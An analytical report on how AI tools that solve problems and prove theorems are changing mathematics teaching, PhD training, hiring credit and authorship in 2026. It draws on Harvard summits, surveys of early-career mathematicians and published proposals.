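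### Class time and homework

Neither trial tested a ban on devices. The nearest evidence comes from schools. *Schools that ban cellphones see uptick in test scores* (Larkin, 2026) describes the first large national study of classroom smartphone policies, which found a modest gain in learning. The effect of a ban in Math 1a could be smaller, because schoolchildren's phones are mainly a distraction, while a university student's laptop can also hold their notes.

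The main argument for a tech-free class is that students should use section time to work with an instructor in a small group, since they can get explanations from a chatbot at any other hour. Kestin's results fit this argument well. He wants AI tutors to take over basic skills and repeated definitions so that teachers can spend their time with students on harder problems. A course could follow his advice fully and still ban screens from the classroom.

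Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School has already changed her teaching in a similar way. Her students used to read long descriptions of business problems before class, but many now put them through ChatGPT and arrive with "accurate but superficial" knowledge. She instead hands out a page or two in class, with no technology in the room, and assigns the longer reading for afterwards (Lamb 2026, *How to teach in era of AI, grade inflation*). In mathematics, this would mean giving students a problem they haven't seen and having them start it together at the board.

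Still, a ban on devices in class covers only a small part of the time students spend on a course. Three 75-minute sections take 3.75 hours a week. According to The Harvard Crimson, students spent an average of seven hours a week outside class on each course in autumn 2025, and mathematics was one of the two departments with the heaviest workloads. If an introductory mathematics course takes the average seven hours, about 65% of the work (7 ÷ 10.75) happens outside class, where both trials suggest AI has the most influence, for better or worse. A student who asks a chatbot for every answer on a problem set is in almost the same position as the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot.

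Andrew Shlomchik, a Harvard undergraduate, thinks introductory courses can accept this. In *AI Is No Siren's Call*, Shlomchik (2026) calls it reasonable to give in on problem sets that a chatbot can easily solve, because a three-hour final exam can still show whether a student knows linear algebra. He is right that the exam can measure this, but students do problem sets in order to learn, and a December exam can only show afterwards whether they did. The Turkish experiment tested a small version of his proposal. Students used AI freely in practice and then took a supervised exam, on which those with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower.

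Short supervised quizzes every week or two would reduce this problem by showing students early on that they can't do the work alone, which the Turkish students didn't realize. Rachel Weber, who teaches urban planning at Harvard, uses ordinary class work for the same purpose. She lets students use AI at home, then builds on the homework in class, where "it becomes apparent who struggled at home". She means that struggling is good, because students who skipped it can't take part properly. Small mathematics sections suit this approach because an instructor can ask anyone to explain a step.

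Stanford's *Generative AI guidance* (2026) sets homework rules for Math 51, a course on linear algebra and multivariable calculus. Students may use AI to make up new examples and to test their grasp of an idea. The guidance advises them to try a problem alone before consulting other people, and afterwards they must write the solution in their own words. This resembles the old rule for working with friends, and it allows something close to what Politou's tutor was built to do. Its weakness is that nobody can tell whether a student thought through the solution or read one on a screen before writing it.

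Neither trial measured the social harm of relying on AI. The Harvard historian Jill Lepore points out that problem sets used to bring students together. Lepore (2026), *Artificial Education*, draws on an MIT committee's report to argue that reliance on AI threatens study groups and office hours as well as problem sets. DeMarco's "community of explorers" partly depends on students being stuck on the same problem on the same evening. A very good tutor could improve everyone's test scores and still weaken that community, so higher scores alone wouldn't settle the question for her.

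### What the courses should contain

The argument so far has assumed that students should learn roughly the same mathematics as before. About 60 educators from around the United States questioned this at the Undergraduate Math Modernization Summit, a three-day meeting at Harvard's Science Center. *With college math stuck in the 20th century*, a summary from the Harvard Department of Mathematics, describes the summit's aim as a broad vision for reforming mathematics education for the roughly 17 million students in American colleges. It says that many students spend hours on problems their phones could solve instantly, and that courses must adapt to AI, data science and other fields.

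That complaint is only half convincing. Phones have long been able to do arithmetic, but schools still teach children to add, because someone with no feeling for numbers can't tell when an answer is absurd. Similarly, almost nobody will need the distance in the plane problem above, but a student who has seen why the shortest line meets the plane at a right angle can use the idea again in statistics, where fitting a line to data by least squares is the same problem in more dimensions. The complaint is much stronger against the twentieth exercise of the same type, which mainly trains speed and accuracy. A course could drop many of these exercises and use the time for setting up problems and interpreting answers.

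The autumn catalogue suggests that Harvard already leans this way. Math 21a emphasizes geometric intuition and strong conceptual understanding, and Math 1a asks students to justify their conclusions and make sense of unfamiliar problems. Harvard could modernize the content and still ban laptops from class, since most of this work requires little more than a pencil and discussion.

### Guidance from the College

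David Deming, the dean of Harvard College, wants guidelines on AI for all undergraduate teaching and set out his first thoughts in an email to students on 2 September. *This Year I Believe We Must Act* (Urundul and Binyamin, 2026) describes his idea as a "barbell approach", which allows AI in some areas and prohibits it in others. He suggested moving away from take-home exams, and accepting or even encouraging AI in courses with a lot of writing. He also wanted instructors to stop trying to detect AI use, because this "damages trust between faculty and students".

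The suggestion about writing provoked a backlash from humanities professors. Mathematics was less controversial, since nearly everyone in the argument, including Shlomchik, supports supervised exams. But instructors across the College are worried. Harvard Magazine reports that two-thirds of the 463 professors who answered a Crimson survey said AI had negatively affected their classes, up from 42% a year earlier. Professors with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but that was presumably also true in 2025, so the increase is probably real.

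On 27 September Deming told a meeting of the Harvard Undergraduate Association that the guidelines would probably be advisory. In The Harvard Crimson's *Deming Says Harvard Must “Move Faster” on AI* (2026), he compares them to a "set of menus" for instructors, ranging from advice on enforcing a ban to advice on building AI into a course. A faculty committee would work out the details, and he didn't expect a vote of the full faculty. He said he was neither encouraging nor discouraging AI use.

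MIT already has a short menu of this kind. An appendix to its committee's August report, which Lepore praises, contains four sample policies that instructors can put in a syllabus. AI is unrestricted in one, allowed only as a support tool in another, required in the third, and strictly prohibited in the fourth (MIT, 2026). Lepore contrasts the report with Deming's approach, and its tone is more worried, but both let the instructor decide.

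This makes sense for mathematics, because the trials suggest that the same student could benefit from a tutor while learning a new topic but be set back by a chatbot while practising it. One rule for the whole College would therefore be wrong for much of a single course. But students take several courses at once and have to remember different rules for each. Advisory guidelines also don't help an instructor who wants to do the right thing but lacks the staff.

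Deming expected more check-ins and oral exams to verify that students had done their own work, and called this "resource intensive". In a large introductory course, giving 200 students a 15-minute oral exam each would take examiners 50 hours, not counting grading. A supervised written exam takes far less staff time, and for calculus it probably measures nearly as much. The September summit's call for more in-person written and oral assessment concerned PhD students, who are few enough to make oral exams practical.

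The College does not appear to have issued the guidelines yet. For now, instructors have the advice that the Bok Center, Harvard's teaching centre, published over the summer, and they are required to post a policy on Canvas. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which includes the College, also changed its senior adviser on generative AI in October. The physicist Christopher Stubbs stepped down and three weeks later joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. His successor, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Professors who already distrust the College's enthusiasm for AI are unlikely to find this reassuring, though an adviser cannot require Kelly to allow laptops in class again.

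## How should a mathematics PhD change?

A doctoral thesis in mathematics has to contain new results, and students have traditionally learned to do research by finding them. AI models can now solve many problems of the size that supervisors give to beginners, so departments have to decide what doctoral students should work on and how to tell whether they have learned to do research.

### What a thesis problem teaches

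In the United States, a mathematics PhD usually takes five or six years. Students spend the first year or two on courses and then take qualifying exams, which test whether they know enough standard material to begin research. Each student then works with a supervisor, who often suggests a problem. A good thesis problem is new but not famous, and the supervisor thinks a beginner could solve it in a year or two, perhaps by adapting a method that worked on a similar problem.

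The student reads the earlier papers, works out small cases and tries an approach that fails. Finding out why it failed usually shows what makes the problem hard, which suggests what to try next. After months of this the student may prove a special case, and later the full theorem, which may interest only a few dozen specialists. By then the student also knows which methods suit which problems, and can often sense where an argument will break down.

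A first project can be much smaller. One respondent to a survey run this autumn by three researchers at MIT (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*) got a first paper because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do those calculations now, but doing them gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD.

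The thesis also showed others that the training had worked. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the thesis a reasonable proxy for being ready to participate independently in mathematics. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) point out that PhD programmes developed when correct proofs of hard results were rare and took a lot of work.

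Thesis problems are easy targets for AI because supervisors pick ones that known methods will probably be enough to solve, and often ones that few specialists have spent much time on. Etingof and Gerovitch write that language models can produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour with little or no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten October problems, which had human proofs of up to 12 pages. A thesis is much longer, but it often consists of several results of about that length.

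OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it attempted for the October release, but specialists had already failed to solve those problems, so its rate on ordinary thesis problems would almost certainly be higher. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), so the model did more than search for exceptions.

A student who hands the problem to a model gets the theorem without working through the failed attempts. One respondent to the survey compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across and check that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the rock in the valley and don't know why the bridge had to stand there. Another respondent sometimes asks AI to explain a paper step by step, and finds it harder each time to work through one unaided: "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider." It is also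 hard to keep looking for ideas when you already have several. A third respondent gets stuck less often with AI, but has missed a few obvious observations because they weren't among its suggestions.

These are people's impressions of their own learning, which can be wrong. In the Turkish school experiment, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam without noticing that they had learned less. But the experiment used exercises on material a teacher had just explained, so it is only weak evidence about research.

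Students can also do all the work themselves and still lose a problem to someone who used AI. One research group told a visiting graduate student about work in progress, which the group had agreed to do with little AI. The visitor then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent's project stalled for several weeks after a fully AI-generated paper appeared on a closely related question. The respondent couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly.

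A student in this position keeps what they have learned, but may lose the publication and perhaps a chapter of the thesis. Fear of this loss also changes how students work. Respondents described avoiding well-known conjectures, no longer sharing unfinished work, and leaving open questions out of their papers so that nobody could give them to a model. These precautions make sense for each student, but they cut students off from the conversations that Thurston observed are how mathematicians learn fastest.

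### The September summit

Harvard's mathematics department and CMSA held a summit on these problems on 17–18 September. Harvard mathematicians Dan Freed, Joe Harris, Mark Kisin and Melanie Matchett Wood organized it. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists 24 participants from 13 universities, including the organizers. Seven were from Harvard, among them Curtis McMullen, Lauren Williams and Michael Brenner, who also works at Google. The others included Daniel Litt, Bryna Kra, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Larry Guth.

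Harvard CMSA's notice for its *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI* describes an invitation-only workshop. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD) spoke on a panel, but they are not among the 24 people listed in the notice.

Tang and Zhao name two recommendations from the summit participants' report. It called for more emphasis on in-person written and oral assessment, and for training students to use AI tools in their research. These fit together because a department that lets students use AI for research can no longer judge their ability from written work alone, so it sometimes needs to see them work or answer questions without AI.

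*What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) argues that doctoral students should gain basic competence in AI and formal methods, such as Lean, for the same reason that programmes expect them all to learn some algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. Many will never use parts of these subjects, but they need to know which tools exist and what they can do. A course in algebra stays useful for decades, but AI tools change within months, so learning to check a model's output will probably stay useful longer than learning to use a particular model.

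The summit's participants offered their nonbinding recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions. They met before most of the autumn's results appeared. The Harvard Crimson reported that OpenAI announced its "more than 100" further solutions three days after the summit ended and wrote that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. The October release came about two weeks later.

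The meeting took place before the October results, which matters a lot for doctoral training. Nobody would spend as much on a thesis problem as OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, but the average October result took only a few hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some participants may already have expected this. Litt wrote three days before the meeting that progress in AI would require "a radical rethinking of our profession". In October, the 32 mathematicians at Harvard CMSA's next summit asked universities and funding agencies to prioritize training and funding students and early-career mathematicians.

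### Courses, exams and supervision

Three groups of mathematicians have made more detailed proposals. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), David Glickenstein of the University of Arizona proposes keeping the existing parts of a PhD but changing what they test. He argues that programmes should explicitly teach "mathematical judgment", which includes recognizing whether a proof works, whether a definition captures the intended idea, and whether to trust a model's answer. The revised paper is dated 17 September, the day the summit opened. CMSA lists it among the summit's additional resources, but that doesn't mean the participants adopted its proposals.

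Glickenstein would normally keep AI out of timed qualifying exams and give perhaps 20 to 30% of each exam to judgment tasks. In one sample question, students evaluate the claim that if a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point, and their integrals (the areas under them) also converge, then the functions approach the limit uniformly. This means that the largest gap between the functions and the limit shrinks to zero.

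The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, show that the claim is false. At any x below 1, the powers shrink towards 0. For example, 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At x = 1 they all equal 1. The area under xⁿ is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to 0, the area under the limit. But for every n, there is an x just below 1 where xⁿ is more than 1/2 and the limit is 0, so the largest gap between xⁿ and the limit never becomes small.

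The student then has to give a true theorem close to the false claim. One answer is Dini's theorem, that continuous functions on a closed interval converge uniformly if they decrease at every point to a continuous limit. The powers of x meet every condition except continuity of the limit, which jumps from 0 to 1. A student who can find the missing condition here is more likely to notice one in a long proof by an AI model.

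In ordinary courses, Glickenstein would let students use AI for explanations, practice problems and help with code, if they disclose its use and check the results. In one proposed assignment, students ask an AI model for a proof, mark the unsupported steps and replace them with valid arguments. This will become harder to run as models make fewer mistakes, and instructors may have to insert the errors themselves.

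The paper also distinguishes rules that rely on students' honesty from changes to the assessment itself. Most existing university policies are rules. The University of Georgia, for instance, treats AI use in a thesis as unauthorized unless the student's committee has approved it, but a committee can't easily see what a student does at home. A thesis defence relies less on honesty because examiners question the student in person. Glickenstein wants students to explain at the defence what AI contributed, how they checked it and why the final argument is correct. He used AI to draft parts of his own paper and discloses this at the start.

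Etingof and Gerovitch want a larger change in how departments judge students. They propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams, mentoring and collaborative work in graduate education, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. They also outline research labs where groups think through a problem together, use AI carefully and check its output. Students could learn there by watching experienced mathematicians decide which output to trust.

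If departments judge students partly by their discussions, students have a reason to hide what they don't understand. Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a conversation between Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, says students need to ask questions and make mistakes, especially early on, "without feeling that every interaction is an examination". A department could reduce this risk by keeping the first year or two of seminars and meetings out of any formal evaluation.

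The most practical advice on supervision comes from a group of researchers in symplectic geometry. Their guidelines, Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), appeared on 19 October, after the October release. They tell supervisors to check whether AI can quickly solve a proposed problem, just as they would check the recent literature. They predict that thesis topics will become more open-ended and that students will be expected to show more independence, creativity and breadth of knowledge in return.

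The geometers want supervisors to support a student's choice to use AI or avoid it, although they also tell students that ignoring AI is "not an option". Students who use it for mathematical content should keep the prompts and answers in something like a lab notebook. They should not give a commercial model their collaborators' unpublished results without consent. Above all, students need regular discussions with their supervisor and other mathematicians so that they don't end up alone with the AI.

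The geometers' proposal also asks institutions to pay for AI tools. The MIT survey suggests that many don't. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least partly themselves, and only 23% named their department or university. Graduate students have low incomes, so a programme that trains them to use AI without paying for it favours students who have other sources of money.

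### A thesis problem solved in the third year

Suppose Maya, a doctoral student, has spent eighteen months on the conjecture that every network of a certain kind contains a particular type of route. She has proved it for networks without triangles. In her third year, an AI company publishes a 40-page proof of the whole conjecture. The proof has passed a Lean check, but it uses an unfamiliar method and barely explains its main step.

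None of the proposals deals with exactly this case, but their general recommendations suggest what her department should do.

| | Glickenstein | Etingof and Gerovitch | Symplectic geometers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI proof appears | Her committee agrees with her which uses of AI are allowed | The department follows her progress through talks and discussion | Her supervisor tests the problem on AI and gives her a broader topic around it |
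| After it appears | She checks the proof and says how she used it | She explains and extends the proof, perhaps in a group | She moves to another question within the topic |
| At the defence | She defends every claim in the thesis without help | Her understanding counts for more than the lost paper | Examiners take longer and assess her creativity and maturity |

The geometers' check would help, but probably less than it seems. Public models failed on all ten of First Proof's June problems in short trials beforehand, yet the best AI system then solved six or seven within a day. A supervisor who spent an afternoon testing Maya's problem on AI in her first year would have learned very little about what AI could do in her third. Testing the problem every few months would give earlier warning, but it would mean repeatedly typing an unpublished idea into a company's product.

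An open-ended topic offers better protection. If Maya's project was to understand which networks have such routes and how to find them, the AI proof answers only one of her questions. Her partial proof may even do something the AI proof doesn't, such as give a fast method for finding a route rather than only show that one exists. In that case, she could try to extend her method to networks with triangles, where she now knows there is a route to find.

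Glickenstein's defence would show whether Maya understands the AI proof, but none of his twelve recommendations concerns how much of a thesis has to be new. Her committee would still have to decide whether a special case of a known theorem and a clear explanation of someone else's proof are enough for a degree. Etingof and Gerovitch's approach helps her most here because it gives less weight to who published first. But she will also need a job at another university, which may still count papers.

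Being fair to Maya is harder if another student, Ben, gave his own problem to a model in the first month. Ben kept his prompts, disclosed everything with his committee's approval, and learned the resulting proof thoroughly. He could explain every line at a defence as well as Maya could, but he has very little experience of being stuck. Questions about the finished proofs wouldn't distinguish the two students. For oral exams, Glickenstein suggests the question "Suppose this approach fails. What would you try next?" That might distinguish them, because Maya has had eighteen months of practice at answering it.

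### The early-career survey

The MIT survey is the best available record of what the students think. Brandenberger and colleagues, who are early-career mathematicians, opened it on 17 September, the day the summit began, and closed it on 8 October. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were from graduate students and the rest were from postdocs. Most respondents were in the United States, with others in Canada, India and several European countries.

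Of the 266 people who answered the survey question about staying in academic mathematics after their current position, 69.9% said the probability that they would stay had gone down over the last couple of months. The question measured only the direction of the change, so a student whose estimate fell from 90% to 85% would have given the same answer as one who had decided to leave.

Brandenberger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has clear limits. They asked people they knew at other universities to forward the survey to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and in group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, and those who worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. The margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 5.5 percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are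 reconsidering their careers, but it doesn't reliably measure the exact share.

Almost all the answers also came in before the October release. Many respondents may have become more pessimistic afterwards, but the survey can't show this.

The written answers are much more varied than the headline figure. Some respondents were pleased. One reported faster and stronger results, and another said that pushing the frontier forward "was, while exciting, never the main point", because they just wanted to know the answers. A third felt both more productive and more pessimistic, because they could now work on several projects at once but expected that within about a year AI would overtake them even at choosing problems. Brandenberger and colleagues printed a random sample of about half the answers, so this variety is unlikely to come from their choice of quotations.

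Several complaints were about supervisors. One respondent had noticed professors referring students who asked for human help to AI. Another was repeatedly asked by different professors to check AI-generated proofs, and felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". A third respondent's supervisor expected heavy AI use, which left less time to learn things slowly. The geometers' guidelines would rule out much of this and require little from a department beyond its professors' time.

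### The student who decided to leave

An anonymous PhD student wrote the open letter *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Proofs and Prompts, 20 October 2026) to explain their decision to leave academia after finishing their doctorate. "Math 2.0" is Terence Tao's name for a mathematics that gives less weight to solving open problems and more to explaining and connecting results. The student says they are leaving because the profession is turning into something they "did not sign up for", not because of job security or AI's superior ability.

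The student loves spending weeks or months on a lemma, failing, going for a walk and trying again. Senior mathematicians who celebrate being free of technical work seem to have forgotten what that work meant to them as beginners. The student would rather discover things than organize and interpret results machines have produced. No new exam or supervision rule can resolve this objection, because it is about the kind of work the student wants to do. Departments may lose people who feel this way and attract others who like explaining.

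The student's letter argues more generally that established mathematicians can use AI well because they have intuition and taste, which they probably developed through years of struggling with hard problems. The student asks how the next generation will develop the same judgment if AI takes over that struggle. Glickenstein and the geometers accept much of this, since both insist that students need technical knowledge to judge what AI produces. But an AI-free exam lasts a few hours, so it doesn't reproduce the months of struggle the student describes.

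A department could protect some of that time by giving beginners small research problems even when AI could solve them, as the respondent with the tedious calculations recommends. Teachers already do this with homework, but it would be much harder to sustain over a whole PhD. Another respondent, who avoids AI to develop as a mathematician, has watched other students use it and publish more. Protected time therefore works best early in the PhD, before students have to compete for jobs, and it works only if supervisors don't expect a paper from it.

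Other mathematicians have tried to persuade students to stay. Two days after the October release, Lozano-Robledo (2026) replied in *What should we tell our students?* to an undergraduate who had hoped for an academic career and was now at a loss. His short answer was "Keep calm and carry on studying math." This is kind advice, but students also need some reason to think there will be work for them.

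In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich assume, for the sake of argument, that AI alone can solve any problem that a human and AI could solve together, though neither thinks this is true today. They argue that society would still want human experts in mathematics, so universities would still need to train them. The need for training does follow from the demand for experts, but they don't show how many experts society would want or who would pay to train them. Koberda admits to sometimes lying awake worrying about jobs.

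Universities can cut funding for mathematics without deciding that mathematicians are unnecessary. *It Is a Small Math Program* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Dartmouth College will not admit new mathematics PhD students next year. D'Agostino, who earned a doctorate there, links the pause to the college's effort to cut $50 million from its spending, and argues that the field needs more programmes like Dartmouth's as AI changes mathematics.

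## What should count as a contribution when AI can prove theorems?

A department can give its doctoral students years to work slowly on small problems, but this won't help them much if other universities still rank job applicants by the theorems they were first to prove. At CMSA on 22–23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed how to change that. The Crimson published its article the day before the summit opened, so none of the remarks Tang and Zhao quote responds to the summit's report.

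The participants split into five working groups on evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI labs. The report that Harvard CMSA published begins with ten top recommendations. Some are uncontroversial, such as explaining mathematics to the public. The most far-reaching is that academic incentives must change, because producing theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades.

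The participants want mathematicians to stop "placing primary value on the first demonstration of a result", particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. Etingof and Gerovitch had made a similar argument on 5 October, predicting the end of an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records.

### What would earn credit instead

The summit's participants want departments to credit people who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. Lei and Ren's simplified Navier–Stokes proof is a good example. The theorem was already known, so they don't get credit for proving it first, but they made it much easier to understand.

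Departments would also credit new questions and conjectures, formalization, the upkeep of shared projects, and resources that other mathematicians use. Independent proofs and partial progress would still count when AI-generated work overlaps with them, because people gain expertise along the way. The list also includes broad knowledge, new ways of using AI, and community leadership. Almost every mathematician has done something on it, and the participants don't rank the items, so it is little help to a committee choosing between a brilliant expositor and the maintainer of a formal library.

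They also propose that a new exposition should cite earlier ones, but a paper that merely uses a result should cite whatever will help the reader most. This would reward good explanations, but it could make the original discoverers harder to find. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman points out that mathematicians cite the work they use directly and not the work behind it, so human contributions may become less visible as more AI-generated proofs build on them.

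In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert had extended. The trick and both papers then appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". But someone who builds on a later, clearer account of those solutions would have no particular reason to cite Sauer, Braun or Alpert.

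### A candidate overtaken by the October release

Suppose Nadia, a postdoc, spends two years proving a theorem. She explains the main idea in a seminar in June and posts her paper on 20 October. The October release, two weeks before her paper, included a proof of the same theorem, completely checked in Lean. If that result was typical, it cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, according to a very rough conversion by Leech and colleagues.

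Under the old practice, OpenAI was first. Mathematicians often share credit for independent discoveries made at about the same time, so a sympathetic referee might still recommend Nadia's paper. But a leading journal could easily reject it because the theorem is no longer new. A hiring committee with no specialist in her field would then see a candidate without a major publication.

Under the summit's proposal, her proof still counts as evidence of expertise. The committee could ask her which approaches failed, and whether her method proves anything that OpenAI's doesn't. If her paper is also the first readable account of the theorem, she gets credit for exposition. Without the June seminar, the committee couldn't be sure that she had the idea before the release.

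The participants also suggest adding documents to applications like Nadia's, such as a communication statement or an explanatory video, and they want hiring rubrics and recommendation letters to recognize the wider range of work. For now, departments could also accept research statements that leave out future plans. Nadia then wouldn't have to reveal ideas that someone could give to a model, but departments would lose some of the best evidence of whether she can choose good questions, a skill the participants want to reward.

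*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a much harsher rule. A committee would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". It would still give credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, and creating concepts or organizing a theory. Under this rule, Nadia would probably lose most of the credit for her proof.

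Guo wrote this rule for judging papers, where it makes some sense, since a second proof may add little to what mathematicians know. But a department hires a person, and two years of hard work can make someone a better mathematician even if a machine proves the same theorem. Under Guo's rule, an unchanged paper can also lose value when a new tool becomes standard. The model behind the October release was not public, so it was hardly a standard tool, but Nadia's paper would lose value if OpenAI releases it.

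### Whether committees can recognize understanding

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) agrees with an emerging view that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced. But hiring committees have long treated publication in a good journal as a sign of ability, and Baker asks who will separate human work from AI work if journals don't. A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues also worried about convincing hiring committees once an AI could replicate the respondent's papers.

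Four days after the summit, Pal and Park (2026) modelled this problem in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*. Both work at Harvard, Pal in the mathematics department. In their model, applicants either study their field deeply or use AI to publish more while understanding less. Departments see only whether an applicant has many papers and whether they passed an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass the interview, and in the main example the others pass 10% of the time.

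In this example, 30% of applicants have high potential and publish many papers whether or not they rely on AI. Another 50% have medium potential and publish many only if they rely on AI. The remaining 20% have few papers and little understanding. Suppose that only the high-potential applicants study deeply. All of them pass because they understand the field, and a tenth of the medium-potential applicants, or 5% of the pool, pass by luck. An applicant with many papers who passes therefore has a 30/35 chance of understanding the field, or about 86%.

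If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes the interview does so by luck, even though the interview is as accurate as before. Departments that can't justify hiring on papers alone would then be right to ignore a pass, so students would still have no reason to study deeply. One department can't fix this by rewarding passes, because at first it would hire only lucky applicants. Pal and Park conclude that departments have to commit together, in advance, to rewarding passes.

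They also show that better interviews can be useless. If a long publication list is enough to get someone hired, departments will hire people who fail the interview, and deep study will disappear however accurate the interview is. So besides adding exposition to their rubrics, departments have to stop hiring people for long publication lists alone.

The model is deliberately simple, and Pal and Park acknowledge that it assumes nobody gains understanding by using AI. In its worst outcome, departments hire nobody, which real departments could not keep up for long because they have calculus classes to teach. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the argument for coordination doesn't depend on them.

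Pal and Park also summarize a more concrete proposal from a working group at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. Committees would read at most three works per applicant and ask for a chalk talk, in which the applicant explains technical work at a board. The talk is better evidence than a communication statement because a chatbot can write the statement in a minute.

Specialists can grade mathematical writing, as First Proof's referees did when they scored exposition separately in October, but fairness is harder to guarantee in hiring. A hiring committee knows whose work it is reading, and an explanatory video favours people who speak fluently and have time to make one. Taste is even harder to judge, because it can take years to learn whether a question was a good one. Until then, a committee has to rely heavily on recommendation letters, which favour students with famous supervisors.

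Priority has an advantage here, because a theorem counts no matter who proved it. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He became famous within weeks, whereas a system based on recommendation letters and presentation skills could easily have overlooked him. But AI weakens this advantage whatever departments decide, because a remarkable proof from an unknown applicant may now have come from a single prompt.

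### Who does the extra work

The summit's participants admit that their changes may temporarily put more work on faculty. In First Proof's June round, grading took about a day and a half of one person's time per solution. At that rate, a committee that read three works by each of ten finalists would need about 46 working days in total. This is probably an overestimate, because the graders also had to check whether each proof was correct.

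Explaining AI proofs could take far more time. If each of the 372 result families in the October release took one mathematician three months, explaining them all would take 93 people a year. The participants praise only explanations of significant results, so considerably fewer would need explaining. Even so, early-career mathematicians need the credit most and would probably do much of the work, so universities could end up paying them to explain proofs that a company had used to promote its models.

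### Which of these tasks AI can do

Formalization is already largely automatic. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic announced in early September that its agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took them 11 days. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours. Around the same time, the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

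This happened less than three weeks after the summit's participants listed formalization among the work that deserves credit. People still need to choose definitions and check formal statements, but this is less work than translating proofs line by line and requires more experience, so it offers fewer openings for beginners.

Exposition looks safer for now, since ProofCouncil scored poorly on it in October. Posing new questions may be safe for longer. *Hostages* (2026) says new theories and essentially new problems are beyond current AI systems, but adds that this is "probably a matter of time". Etingof and Gerovitch also accept that AI may eventually become better than people at posing questions.

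Departments may therefore have to update any list of creditable work every few years. Etingof and Gerovitch prefer talks and discussions, which should remain useful tests for longer because they show what a person understands, whatever machines can produce.

### Who signs an AI proof

The summit's participants accept that no single template for authorship fits every paper. Large groups could list each person's role, such as investigation, validation or writing, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles aren't clear, the authors together must understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean has checked the proof.

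The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is stricter about who can be an author. It reserves credit and responsibility for humans, and makes human authors answerable for citations as well as correctness. Alper, Barany and colleagues wrote it over eight months, after a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it.

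Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, defends its rule that only humans can be authors. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he calls the rule a political statement rather than something that follows from the concept of an author. He was answering mathematicians who refused to sign because they would sometimes credit an AI system that finds a valid proof. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed, but commented on the declaration's website that allowing only human authors is "already (!) unrealistic".

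AI companies assign authorship differently. OpenAI was the only author listed on its May paper about Erdős's distance conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck says that the whole company achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Most publishers wouldn't allow an AI author because they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't take responsibility for a paper.

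| Rule or practice | Who signs | Who answers for mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October summit | The authors, with their roles listed if the group is large | The authors together |
| Leiden Declaration | Humans only | The human authors |
| OpenAI | The company | The company |
| Anthropic | Claude | The byline leaves this open |

Readers normally use a byline to learn who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. Anthropic's practice is more open about where a proof came from, while OpenAI's at least names someone who can correct or withdraw it. Mathematicians have used collective names before. A group of mainly French mathematicians has published textbooks under the invented name Nicolas Bourbaki since the 1930s, but its members understood what they had written.

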